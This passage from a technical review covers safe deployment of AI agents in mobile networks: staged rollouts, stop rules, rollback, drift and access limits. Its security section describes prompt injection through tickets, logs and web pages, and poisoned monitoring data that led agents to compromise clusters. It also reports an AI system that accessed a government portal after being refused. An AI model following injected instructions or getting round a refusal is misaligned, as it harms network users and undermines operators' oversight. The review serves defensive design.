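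Negotiating agents can also reach a poor deal for reasons unrelated to the network. One is anchoring, where later offers stay close to the first. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (2026) reports that randomising the anchor raised energy savings to as much as 25%, with an average response time of 0.95 s. Another is selective memory. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that look up past deals before making an offer. If the search favours deals that worked, the agents never see the leaner ones that failed, which are the only records of how lean a deal can be before it fails. The agents then drift towards breaking the service guarantee, and their memory becomes more skewed over time. In a simulated queue whose ideal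 bargain the researchers could calculate, correcting the search brought the agents closer to that bargain than five other memory designs did.

Xia and colleagues tested commercial models against their arbiter, not against each other. A ChatGPT-5.6 agent began by demanding an unachievable 20 Mbit/s, and in a separate test a Claude Sonnet 5 agent began with an energy cap that was too low. After each round, the arbiter reported how far the target had been missed and which limit was responsible. In the median run, the ChatGPT agent had a workable target after one round and the Claude agent within three. Even so, the agents missed their targets in 24% and 29% of all rounds, compared with 79% and 82% when they learned only whether they had succeeded. Claude had set its cap at exactly the last measured consumption, so the next small fluctuation pushed consumption over the cap.

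Nobody seems to have shown that negotiation between language models settles on a stable result in a radio network. The studies show that agents can agree, often within seconds, but each agreement covers only the conditions at the time. If agents renegotiate every minute using minute-old measurements, each deal can overshoot just as a numerical correction can. A convincing test would run for hours with several agents and repeated bursts of load, and record whether the settings stop changing between bursts. Repeating Natanzi and Tang's experiment with language models in place of the two rule-based agents would be a good start, because they designed their arbiter to accept proposals from any kind of agent.

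## Releasing a change in stages, watching it and undoing it

Some bad changes will pass every check, and some clashes between controllers appear only under live traffic. An operator can still limit the harm by changing a few cells first and being ready to undo the change. Mobile operators worked this way long before language models. *A Composition Framework for Change Management* (Mahimkar, Andrade and colleagues, 2021) describes the routine at AT&T, where engineers test a change in the laboratory, try it on a small part of the live network, compare performance before and after, and then decide whether to release it everywhere.

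### The procedure

For a radio setting, the steps are roughly these:

1. *Store the present state.* Software saves the current settings of every cell it is about to change, along with recent KPIs.
2. *Pick the cells.* Trial cells get the new value, and comparison cells keep the old one.
3. *Fix the stop conditions.* Engineers write down which results would end the trial before they have seen any, because it is easy to explain away a bad figure afterwards.
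4. *Apply the change.* Software writes the new value to the trial cells and reads it back.
5. *Wait* until there is enough data.
6. *Compare* the trial cells with the comparison cells and with their own past.
7. *Widen or undo.* If the results are good, the change goes to more cells and the procedure returns to step 4.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out that a change can be correct in its final state but unsafe while software is applying it. Suppose phones move between cells A and B, in either direction, once the other cell is 3 dB stronger. To shift load to B, an agent wants phones to move there while B is still up to 4 dB weaker, and to return only once A is 10 dB stronger. If the agent changes the threshold for moving to B and then fails before changing the one for returning to A, a phone that receives B 3.5 dB weaker than A meets both conditions and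 switches back and forth between the cells. Changing the return threshold first avoids this, and an undo should restore the two thresholds in the opposite order, starting with the one for moving to B.

The stadium request doesn't fit the procedure well, because it covers only eight cells for one evening. A trial at noon would show little, since a minimum share matters only when the cell is full. The operator could instead rehearse the change at an earlier match, in one or two of the cells, with test cameras.

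### Choosing cells that can be compared

In *Reflection*, Qureshi, Mahimkar and colleagues found 747 distinct combinations of about 250 settings across 8,000 4G base stations. Results from ten trial cells of the same type are therefore a poor guide to the rest. Their method first picks base stations that differ as much as possible in equipment, settings and surroundings, with three for each combination. It reserves 30% of the trial places for examining the characteristics that seem to matter. On a year of data from a large US operator, trials on 1% to 1.5% of base stations were enough to identify the main characteristics behind poor results.

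Comparison cells should resemble the trial cells in hardware, band and traffic. Mahimkar and colleagues suggest using immediate neighbours with the same hardware version. That works if the change affects only the trial cells, but many radio changes also affect neighbouring cells. In *Quantifying the Service Performance Impact of Self-Organizing Network Actions*, Roy, Applegate and colleagues say a new antenna tilt can affect a tower's immediate neighbours.

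Suppose a change raises failed call set-ups in the trial cell from 0.5% to 1.0%, and the phones it turns away push the neighbouring cell's rate up to 0.8%. Comparing the trial cell with that neighbour shows a gap of only 0.2 points, while comparing it with an unaffected cell shows the true increase of 0.5 points. Spillover can also make a bad change look good. In one test in *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks* (2025), a change raised throughput in the target cell by 20.9%, from 59.9 to 72.4 Mbit/s, but overloaded the neighbour and badly degraded its signal quality. Using that neighbour as the comparison cell would have made the change look even better.

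The cells that border a trial cell should have their own stop conditions but be left out of the comparison. Comparison cells should be at least one ring further out. If the first trial uses scattered single cells, the next stage should use a block of adjacent cells, because a trial on scattered cells can't show what happens when all of a cell's neighbours change too.

Averages over all the cells can also mislead. Mahimkar and colleagues show a day on which throughput rose on one carrier frequency and fell on two others, which a combined figure could have hidden. Changing the size of the trial group during the rollout can also distort the results. If 1% of cells have the new setting on a quiet Monday and 50% on a busy Friday, most of the trial data come from Friday, so pooling the two days makes the new setting look worse than it is. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged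 Rollout Framework* (2019), which deals with software features, avoids this by keeping the trial and comparison groups the same size as each other at every stage and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

### How long to wait

The figures in this example are invented. Normally 0.5% of call set-ups fail, and the operator wants to notice if a change doubles that to 1.0%. It accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real doubling. The number of call attempts it needs is about

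n = [(2.33 × √(0.005 × 0.995) + 1.28 × √(0.01 × 0.99)) ÷ 0.005]² ≈ 3,400.

The 2.33 and 1.28 are the normal distribution's values for the 1% and the 90%. The square roots account for chance variation in the number of failures, and the 0.005 is the rise to detect. In 3,400 attempts, the operator would expect 17 failures at the normal rate and 34 at the doubled rate, so it sets the alarm at about 27.

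One cell with 600 attempts an hour takes about 5.7 hours (3,400 ÷ 600) to collect enough attempts. Ten such cells take about 34 minutes but expose ten times as many users per hour. If the operator undoes the change as soon as it has the result, both approaches cause about 17 extra failed set-ups. The number of cells matters more for severe faults. If the change blocks every call, one minute of data is enough to notice, but one cell loses 10 calls in that minute and ten cells lose 100. It therefore makes sense to start with one cell for a few minutes and then expand to ten.

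The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the operator knows the normal rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate that rate from an equally large comparison group, it needs about 7,750 attempts in each group. With a larger comparison group, the number needed in the trial cells falls back towards 3,400. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, but a phone usually tries again at once after a failed attempt, so failures come in clusters.

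The 1% risk of a false alarm applies to a single check of the data. If software checks each new minute of data separately for six hours, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 97%. Sequential tests, like those in the 2019 framework, set their thresholds so that the overall risk across all checks stays at the chosen level.

Operators have often waited much longer than six hours. Qureshi and colleagues compare the 14 days before an upgrade with the 14 days after it, which was standard practice with the tool they used. They count a base station as worse if its median performance drops by more than three times its usual deviation.

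### An agent that acts every second

A cell with 600 call attempts an hour gets one every six seconds on average. An agent that acts every second, like AgentRAN's power agent, makes about six decisions between attempts. By the time the cell has had 3,400 attempts, the agent has made about 20,400 decisions, and the operator can't tell from call failures which decisions were bad.

Roy and colleagues encountered this problem with self-organising functions, which change settings so often that there is no stable period to use as a baseline. Their tool, Veracity, learns how service quality normally depends on load, users' movements and radio conditions. After a change, it predicts what the quality should be under the present conditions and compares the prediction with the measured quality.

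In one example, a tower serves five users at 10 Mbit/s each. Changing the antenna's tilt brings in five more people who had no coverage. The nearby users now get 8 Mbit/s each and the distant users get 4, so the average falls to 6. A simple before-and-after comparison of average speed would make the change look harmful, although five people have gained service.

In a month of data from 643 towers, 114 of 119 significant falls in throughput coincided with unusual load, movement or radio conditions. The researchers traced the other five to configuration changes and upgrades. An agent that blamed its latest action for every drop would probably be wrong much of the time. But a bad setting can itself cause unusual load, so settings may have caused some of the 114 as well.

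For such an agent, the operator can treat the agent itself as the change. The operator runs one fixed version of the model, prompt and limits in some cells but not others, and compares the two groups over days. If the prompt changes partway through, the trial has to start again. Throughput and delay can be measured within seconds, so software can use them to stop individual actions that go badly wrong.

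### Stop rules and limits on speed

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends specifying the limits, the measurements that reveal a breach, the rollback action and the time allowed for it. For the stadium rehearsal, the rules might look like this (the values are invented):

| What happens | Response | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A test emergency call fails in a trial cell or a neighbour | Undo | 1 minute |
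| A trial cell stops reporting | Undo | 2 minutes |
| 27 or more of 3,400 call set-ups fail | Undo | 5 minutes |
| Data from the comparison cells are missing | Don't widen | Until the data return |
| A second undo in the same cell on the same day | Block further changes and call an engineer | At once |

Ordinary code should enforce these rules, so that an agent can't decide to skip them. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes such a system for networks in general, which saves each device's configuration before a change and automatically restores it if a later check fails or health measurements get too bad. AT&T's system checks for problems over several time scales, because a collapse shows up within minutes but a slight deterioration may take days to appear.

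A stop rule can also miss failures that its formula leaves out. Mahimkar and colleagues note that new software may report failed calls under a new code. Until someone adds that code to the KPI's formula, those failures don't count, and the new software looks better than it is.

The response to a breach needs more thought for emergency traffic. If the stadium cells breach the limit on harm to other users during a real incident, an automatic return to 10% would cut off the cameras. The operator could decide beforehand to fall back to 20% instead and call the duty manager.

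Limiting the speed of a rollout gives the stop rules time to work. *Coordinating Rolling Software Upgrades* notes that changing base stations one after another does the least harm but takes the longest, while changing them all at once is fastest but does the most harm. An example schedule from Mahimkar and colleagues allows changes to at most 300 base stations a night, in at most three regions, with no more than 150 in any one region. In practice, AT&T's configuration changes took an average of 35 nightly maintenance windows to cover more than 60,000 base stations, or about 1,700 a night.

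An agent could write to all 60,000 cells in an hour. If each stage may be at most ten times as large as the one before, the agent changes 10 cells, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and then the remaining 48,890. Observing each stage for a full day, to include the busy hours, takes five days in total. The limit has to cover all agents together, because twenty agents that each stay within their own limit can still change twenty times as many cells as one.

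### AT&T's record, and what newer systems report

Mahimkar and colleagues give approximate yearly figures from three years of use on AT&T's 4G and 5G base stations. Each trial covered hundreds of base stations, and each full release covered tens of thousands.

| Type of change | Trials a year | Approved for full release | Full releases rolled back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software upgrade | About 160 | About 16 | Fewer than 2 |
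| Configuration change | About 200 | About 20 | Fewer than 2 |

Nine in ten trials did not lead to a full release. The paper doesn't break down the reasons, and some trials may have been repeat attempts at the same change. At most about one in sixteen of the released changes were rolled back. That is a good record, but it excludes problems that engineers fixed with a patch or by halting the release only for the affected equipment. The paper also doesn't compare these results with unstaged releases, and the researchers all worked for AT&T.

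The performance-comparison tool agreed with the engineers on all 60 effects they had labelled, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The changes behind those effects each covered tens of thousands of base stations, so the tool had far more data than a ten-cell trial would produce. People still decided whether to roll back a change when performance got only very slightly worse.

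AT&T's nationwide outage, three years after that paper, began in shared equipment and reached everyone within three minutes, so no unaffected users were left to protect. Staging works only if the operator can change one part of the network without affecting the rest.

Automatic rollback is common in newer designs. *MANATEE* (2026) moves traffic to a new version of an xApp in steps, for example 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and returns to the old version if the new one performs worse. Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Cassava Autonomous Network* says that the company's agents assess each change to 4G and 5G radio settings and decide whether to keep it or roll it back. NVIDIA describes long-running agents that do much the same. But nobody seems to have published how often a language-model agent on a live mobile network has rolled back a change, or failed to roll one back when it should have.

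### What an undo leaves behind

Restoring a setting doesn't always restore the service, and it never gives back what users have already lost.

| Change | How the undo works | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slice share or scheduler weight | The old value takes effect almost at once | Lost video and failed calls |
| Power, tilt or handover margin | The old value takes effect within seconds or minutes | Some phones stay on the wrong cell until their next handover |
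| A setting that requires a cell restart | The cell restarts again | A second interruption |
| A core change that disconnects phones | Engineers restore the old configuration | Mass reconnection, and devices that stay offline until someone restarts them |
| An order sent to another company's system | Someone sends a correction | Whatever the other company did in the meantime |

Even a perfect rollback within a minute can't help someone whose emergency call has already failed. Where possible, a change should therefore be tried with test calls before it affects real users.

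AT&T took far longer to reconnect phones than to remove the fault. The security executive Andy Ellis said in SC Magazine that the company didn't seem to have planned for a graceful return to service. According to Converge Digest's *Network Configuration Error Blamed for AT&T Wireless Outage*, AT&T has since improved its registration systems to handle more devices and recover faster. A rollback plan for the core network should specify the order in which phones may reconnect.

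*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before an agent is allowed to take them and controlling them more strictly. It also treats rollback as a recovery procedure that needs testing and that covers the agent's memory and tool versions. If an operator restores the 10% share but the agent's memory still records that the cameras need 30%, the agent may raise the share again. A good test is to put a harmless but detectable fault into a trial cell and time how long the system takes to detect it and restore the old value.

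### When other changes have followed

Suppose an agent changes a cell at 17:00, and at 17:30 an engineer corrects a handover margin in the same cell because calls are dropping. At 18:00 a stop rule triggers. If the software restores the whole configuration from before the agent's change, it also removes the engineer's correction, and calls start dropping again.

Restoring only the agent's own setting can fail too. Suppose the slices' minimum shares add up to 100%, and the agent lowers the ticketing slice's minimum from 20% to 10%. Another application then gives the freed 10 points to a broadcaster. Restoring ticketing to 20% would bring the total to 110%, which the cell can't deliver.

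The software should record the old and new value of every setting it changes. Before undoing a change, it should check that the setting still has the value it wrote and that the old value is still valid alongside the other current settings. If either check fails, it can undo the later changes first, newest to oldest, or work out a new configuration and send it through the usual checks. The simplest precaution is to stop other controllers from changing the trial cells and their neighbours until the observation period ends, except in emergencies.

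### A way in that doesn't depend on the network

An undo command only works if it can reach the equipment. During upgrades of virtual routers at AT&T, some installations failed because the management connection failed, and staff had to deal with them by hand. Mahimkar and colleagues concluded that operators need "out of band access", meaning a connection that doesn't run over the network under repair. Rogers had no such connection when its core network failed in 2022.

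The backup connection to a cell site could be a fixed line or a modem on a competitor's network. The login system, the stored configurations, the engineers' phones and the switch that stops the agent must also work without the operator's own core network.

The equipment can also undo a change on its own. NETCONF, the protocol that O1 normally uses for configuration, has an optional feature called confirmed commit. With it, the equipment applies the new settings but returns to the old ones unless the sender confirms the change within a set time, ten minutes by default. If the change cuts the connection, the sender cannot confirm it, so the old settings come back without anyone visiting the site.

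### Drift after a sound release

A change that was right when it was released can become wrong months later as new buildings block the signal, traffic grows, and other controllers adjust the neighbouring cells. Elkael and colleagues call it "intent drift" when a gap opens between the state the operator asked for and the network's actual state.

Some drift is visible in the settings. The stadium intent ends at 23:00, but deleting it doesn't necessarily restore the previous share, so the eight cells could stay at 30% for months. A nightly program can compare every live setting with its approved value and the active intents, and report any cell still at 30% after the intent has ended.

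In other cases the settings are correct but the results have changed, and the operator can detect this only by continuing to measure them against the original targets. Suppose that a cell's failure rate starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a week, so that it doubles in 50 weeks. With about 100,000 attempts a week, the weekly rate varies by about 0.02 points by chance, so an operator who compared each week only with the last would miss the rise. Comparing each week with the rate at the time of release would show it after about ten weeks. The operator can also leave a few cells on the old setting to check whether the new one is still better.

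An agent's behaviour can also drift from its instructions. Elkael and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that keeps cutting the power of some devices by 3 dB at peak hours, even though the operator has prioritised efficient use of the spectrum then. Each cut is within the agent's limits, so the pattern would be visible only in a review of many decisions together.

The models used to monitor the network can also go out of date. *RANPilot* (2026) measured how routine reconfiguration affects AI models in the radio network. Adding a radio unit, for instance, creates handovers that were not in a model's training data, and the resulting shift in traffic data sharply reduced the accuracy of models without retraining. If a stop rule uses predictions from one of these models, the operator should test the model again after every large release, before relying on it to assess the next release.

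## Limiting what an agent can reach and which data it trusts

Checks, stop rules and rollback all rely on data about the network, so someone who can alter that data may get a harmful change past them. An agent built on a language model also reads more kinds of data than older control software. Mayhoub and colleagues list intents, logs, policies, standards, tool descriptions and records of past decisions, in addition to measurements.

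### What an agent reads, and who could alter it

| Input | Who could alter it |
| --- | --- |
| Requests | Staff, anyone with a stolen login, and customers whose software may send intents |
| KPIs | Someone who controls a base station, or an xApp that can write to the shared database; phones can also send false signal reports |
| Alarms and logs | The vendor, and outsiders whose text the software copies into the log |
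| Trouble tickets | Customers, call-centre staff and contractors |
| Manuals and standards | The vendor, and anyone who can edit the operator's document store |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool server |
| Messages from other agents | Anyone who controls, impersonates or has misled one of those agents |
| The agent's own memory | Anyone who misled the agent earlier |
| Public web pages | Almost anyone |

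A false measurement can cause a wrong change even if the agent reasons correctly. Suppose the target for each of the twelve stadium cameras is 5 Mbit/s and each gets only 3, but altered reports show 6. The agent may then give capacity back to other users and make the pictures worse. Older controllers are also vulnerable to false measurements.

Hidden instructions are a problem specific to language models. The model receives the operator's instructions and the data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. If a ticket contains a sentence worded like an order, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. Gajjar and Shah, who want language models to direct the network, call this wider exposure to attack perhaps the most critical barrier to using them there. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) warns that ordinary input checks have trouble detecting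 instructions hidden in legitimate-looking requests from business customers.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* explains that an attacker who can influence an agent that already has access doesn't need to break into the management layer. The base station then receives a valid command from a valid account.

### What researchers have measured

Most of the measured attacks on Open RAN controllers involve numerical machine learning. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025), altered data misled an xApp and a power-saving rApp. Lu and colleagues describe one study in which a malicious xApp corrupted the KPIs in the controller's database, and another in which compromised phones or jammers falsified signal-power reports.

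In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026), a jammer with a limited budget disrupts selected slice transmissions to mislead a controller that learns from the results. Protecting the measurements from tampering wouldn't stop this attack, because the interference is real.

The best evidence on language-model agents comes from outside telecoms. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied agents that run companies' IT systems. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), crafted requests planted misleading entries in the monitoring data, and the agents then compromised their own server clusters. Software that cleaned the data according to its structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance.

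*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions planted in industrial documents and found that they succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Instructions to falsify a value worked best, succeeding in 97% of predictive maintenance trials, probably the task most like network operations. Instructions to break the output format succeeded 61% to 71% of the time. An operator's format check would catch the broken output but miss the falsified values, which were the more successful attack. These rates apply to the models and attacks in that test, and a telecom agent might do better or worse.

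*6G Needs Agents* (2026) calls for security tests designed for telecom agents, including tests of their resistance to prompt injection. It isn't clear how many published systems check the data they receive. In *SoK: Semantic Decision Engines in Network Control Loops*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded such a check in 9 of 129 groups of papers. Two language models that independently coded the same papers agreed that 40 groups had one. The definitions used in the two counts differed somewhat, and the researchers declined to estimate how common these checks are.

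### Public web pages and RAN Guardian

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian uses public data to prepare the mobile network for large events. According to the company, one agent scans sources such as online directories and social media for upcoming events in Germany and estimates their size and location. Another assesses whether antennas near these events can handle the traffic. A third carries out the recommended measures, such as reallocating resources or adjusting configurations. A fake event, or an inflated attendance figure for a real one, could therefore influence a live network.

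The company says only that the information is "automatically verified by the agent". It doesn't say what the agent compares the information with, or whether a person sees the list. It also doesn't say whether the later agents receive the original web text or only fields such as date and place. If they receive the original text, an instruction hidden in an event listing could reach the agent that changes the network. Nobody seems to have reported such an attack on RAN Guardian.

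Checking one website against another would be weak verification, because listing sites copy from each other and one person can post on several. The venue's own calendar would be better. Real-time measurements also help, and Deutsche Telekom says that the second agent monitors them. If no crowd turns up, load on the cells stays low, and a system that waits for real load before changing anything would do nothing.

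In a separate description of its security approach, Deutsche Telekom says that it gives AI agents unique identities and monitors them for unusual behaviour, and that their rights to read and write data can be defined. The description doesn't mention RAN Guardian, so it's unclear which of these controls apply to it.

### Narrow rights, and reading kept apart from writing

Each agent needs its own account. If five agents share one, engineers can't tell which of them made a change, and they can't block one without stopping all five. Giving each account narrow rights also reduces what an attacker gains by misleading any one agent.

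*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) recommends that the operator explicitly authorise each application when it registers and restrict which base stations it can read from or control. Rights to individual settings are harder to manage. The Open RAN specifications define hundreds of settings and change often, so permissions written by hand soon become outdated or too broad. The paper suggests granting rights by task instead.

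An agent that reads tickets or web pages should have no tool for changing the network. Instead, it can fill in a fixed form for a second agent, which acts on the form without seeing the original text. This keeps hidden instructions away from the agent that can change the network, as long as the form has no free-text field. The form can still contain false values, such as an attendance of 60,000 for an empty stadium. The model in *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) follows part of this design. It gathers evidence through restricted tools and can only propose a correction, which the operator must approve.

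Some outside text still has to reach a model, for example in logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating the log fields written by the provider's systems from those that outsiders can fill in, then shortening the outsiders' text and marking it as data. A model may still follow instructions in the marked text, so this can't be the only protection. The paper's prototype keeps the two kinds of field separate in only one place.

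### Limits at the interface

AgentRAN's bounds appear in the model's prompt, where hidden instructions can cause the model to ignore them. Code at the interface can still reject a command that exceeds the bounds, because the hidden instructions can't change that code. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues for this kind of limit because it holds even if an attacker has compromised the agent's reasoning.

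The strictest way to limit an agent is to never run anything the model writes. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a computer security paper, does this by having software match the model's recommendation to a command on an approved list. A misled model could still choose an approved command for the wrong equipment, so the list should also limit which equipment the commands can target.

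An operator can use NACM, a standard access-control model, to specify which parts of the O1 configuration each account can read or write. NACM can't limit values to a range or changes to certain times of day, so a gateway in front of O1 has to enforce those limits. Sharma (2026), in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, says that no standard mechanism yet intercepts each AI decision before it changes a live network. Operators that want one have to build it or buy a vendor's proprietary one.

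### Signed data, third-party applications and logs

The O-RAN Alliance's security group assumes an attacker is always present in the network. Its annual security update (O-RAN Alliance, 2025) lists encryption and integrity protection for A1, O1 and E2. These protections reveal whether anyone has altered a message between two systems, and a digital signature can do the same for a stored file, but neither shows that the data are true. Someone who controls a base station can send false KPIs over a secure connection, and a malicious xApp can change correct KPIs after they arrive.

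*AI-Native Open RAN* (2026) therefore recommends comparing reports with independent evidence and restricting a controller's authority when they disagree. In the camera example, the altered reports add up to 12 × 6 = 72 Mbit/s, but the core receives only 36 Mbit/s. Software that detected this gap could stop the agent from lowering the cameras' share until an engineer had investigated.

An attacker can also alter an operator's request, or intent, in transit. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) points out that existing systems check an intent's form but not whether someone has tampered with it, and tests a detector for such tampering. Digitally signing intents would be a simpler defence against tampering in transit, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had the operator's login.

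For third-party rApps and xApps, the O-RAN Alliance requires the vendor to sign the software and list its components, and the management layer to check the signature. The signature check stops someone from swapping the package for a malicious one, but the genuine package may still have flaws. If an rApp calls a hosted language model, the signature doesn't cover the model, so the provider could replace it and the check would still pass. The operator should still test each new version in isolation.

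Logs can show what led to a wrong change, though they don't prevent it. The O-RAN requirements include recording when each event happened and which element produced it, limiting access to the logs, and protecting them from alteration. One way to make tampering visible is for each entry to include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. To hide a change to an old entry, someone would have to rewrite all the later ones. This would change the latest hash, so a copy of the original hash kept elsewhere would expose the tampering.

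*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also recording agents' prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests storing identifiers and hashes with pointers to the full content, because logging everything is expensive. Few operators seem to have such records. In a 2026 TM Forum survey of 130 operators, 72% believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence. A complete log also preserves any hidden instructions, so an agent that investigates incidents should treat the log as untrusted text.

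### Gaps in the Open RAN requirements

The O-RAN Alliance's threat analysis covers more than 160 threats. In 2024 the Alliance added 39 concerning AI and machine learning, based on lists that other organisations had published in 2021 and 2023. The update covers data poisoning and input manipulation but doesn't mention prompt injection, which the Alliance may have added since March 2025.

The Alliance also compared its requirements with a four-stage US model for networks that trust no user or device by default. Most of the requirements matched the second stage, "Initial", and automated access management was one of the gaps.

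ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) has sections on rApps, xApps, logging and least-privilege access over O1. ETSI based the June 2025 edition on version 9 of the O-RAN Alliance's document, but the Alliance had already reached version 11 that February. An operator that writes the ETSI edition into a supplier's contract should check which newer requirements it lacks.

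### Agents that exceed their permitted scope

An agent can also exceed its authority without any attacker. Pearce writes that recent incidents have renewed concern about giving AI systems more autonomy, including one in which an AI system accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied. This matters to operators because they are considering giving agents write access to networks that carry emergency calls. Pearce asks how much autonomy operators can safely allow if they can't prove that an agent stayed within its limits.

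The portal incident suggests that a mobile network has to block a refused change on every route to a cell. If a gateway rejects a 60% share over O1, the agent might send an A1 policy with the same effect or ask another agent to make the change.

Operators also worry about third-party agents. AT&T is working on ways to verify that agents seeking access to customer accounts really act for those customers, according to Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*.

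### Rights for the stadium request

The agent that manages the emergency slice during the match needs very little access. The values below are invented for a case where the other slices together hold 60% of each cell.

| Area | The agent needs | The agent must not have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio settings | Write access to the emergency slice's minimum share, from 30% to 40%, in the eight stadium cells | Write access to other cells, templates, power, tilt or handover margins |
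| Time | Write access from 17:00 to 23:00 on match day | A way to extend its own access |
| Measurements | KPIs of the eight cells and their neighbours | Subscribers' identities, their locations or the video itself |
| Records | Read access to the site register and current settings | Write access to the register, the stop rules or the log |
| Outside text | The fields of the approved policy | Web pages, tickets and social media |
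| Other systems | A channel for reporting to the duty manager | Rights to install applications, create accounts or change the core |

If an agent with write access to the site register mixed up the stadium and the hospital, it could edit the register so that its mistake passed the lookup.

A separate program, with write access only for this task, should restore the 10% share at 23:00. If the agent had to do it, its access could expire first. If the match runs late, the duty manager can postpone both the restoration and the expiry of the agent's access.

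With these rights, the worst a misled agent could do to other users is keep the slice's share at 40% in eight cells for six hours. If the slice reserves its blocks outright, everyone else's portion falls from 90% to 60%, a cut of one third. That would be unpleasant at a full stadium, but the same agent with a network-wide account could do it in thousands of cells. The lower limit of 30% protects the cameras. Once the share is at 30%, an agent misled by false reports of 6 Mbit/s per camera can't lower it further, because the gateway would reject the command.

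## Deciding which changes people must approve

Access rights determine which actions an agent can take. The operator must also decide which of those it may take without a person's approval. In 2026, some operators let software make routine radio changes on its own, while others were still deciding under what conditions to allow this.

### What operators let software do alone

TelecomTV's *Agentic AI "not even a teenager"* says real deployments of agents are rare and names Deutsche Telekom as a pioneer. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which runs on Google's Gemini models, adjusts the mobile network around large events. The company says the system, launched in November 2025, triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. In the Carnival season of February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites around about 130 events and adjusted the five that reached peak load.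 The company is now extending it to the Czech Republic and Croatia.

Deutsche Telekom's agents make most decisions themselves, but they choose from a finite list of actions that the company considers safe, according to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025). A human team reviews what the agents did and can stop them at any point. Ahmed Hafez, who is responsible for AI in the company's networks, explained this approach at an industry forum. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company still requires human approval for critical changes.

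A list of safe actions is a sound idea, but it also needs to limit where and in how many cells each action can be used. Switching off one quiet cell can be safe, but doing the same to every seventh cell in a city may not be. The list will also need rewriting for MINDR, the successor that Deutsche Telekom planned to put into production later in 2026. MINDR also covers transport links and the core, where the largest outages began.

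Verizon plans to install Ericsson's controller for rApps across the United States. The companies' announcement, carried in Investing News Network's *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*, describes one rApp as fully autonomous: it adjusts the coverage pattern of large antenna arrays around the clock. Another rApp, written by Verizon, moves home broadband devices from 4G to 5G without staff having to deal with failed handovers. According to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)*, Verizon has yet to test the applications that would detect a faulty cell, explain the cause and correct it.

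Ericsson's joint programme with the Australian operator Telstra is at an earlier stage. In October 2025, Ericsson described it as a laboratory for experiments plus "proof points" to validate the results. A year later, the two companies set up a working group on how agents should share and use knowledge about a network, as TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)* reports. Neither announcement includes giving an agent control of live radio settings. In a separate trial, Telstra's software moved network applications off faulty servers within minutes and without human help, according to techAU's *Telstra reveals AI-powered self-healing network at MWC 2026* (2026).

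Orange has set out four stages in which software first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within defined boundaries, and finally coordinates work across several parts of the network. Orange's Philippe Ensarguet wants operators to earn trust and prove business value at each stage, according to RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026). RCR Wireless News' *Prioritise AI outcomes over agent numbers, says Orange* (2026) reports that he would judge success by results such as faster repairs and fewer disruptions for customers, rather than by the number of agents running. In TM Forum's *Why Orange is treading carefully with agentic AI*, he says the technology works but obstacles remain to using it at scale in commercial operations.

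### Which of these are language-model agents, and who measured them

In these announcements, "autonomous" refers to very different kinds of software. Nothing in Verizon's announcement suggests that a language model chooses the antenna pattern, so its results provide little evidence about agents that interpret written requests. Ericsson (2026) launched an agent of that kind in February, an "agentic rApp" that customers rent through Amazon's cloud and engineers can instruct in ordinary language. Vivo in Brazil was testing it at the time, according to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*.

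| System | What it does without a person | Language model? | Who reports the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAN Guardian, Deutsche Telekom | Adjusts sites during large events | Yes | The operator |
| Antenna rApp, Verizon | Reshapes cell coverage continuously | None mentioned | Operator and vendor |
| Server recovery, Telstra | Moves software to healthy servers | Apparently, since it uses MCP and retrieval | The operator |
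| Agentic rApp, Vivo Brazil | In testing | Yes | No results yet |
| Fault handling, DNB in Malaysia | Diagnoses and resolves radio faults under supervision | "Agentic AI", of an unstated kind | TM Forum validated the level |

The last row comes closest to an outside check. TM Forum validated DNB's system at level 4 for three of five categories of radio fault, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia*. DNB says these three account for 98% of its daily incidents. But TM Forum represents operators and their suppliers, and an autonomy level doesn't show what share of repairs went wrong.

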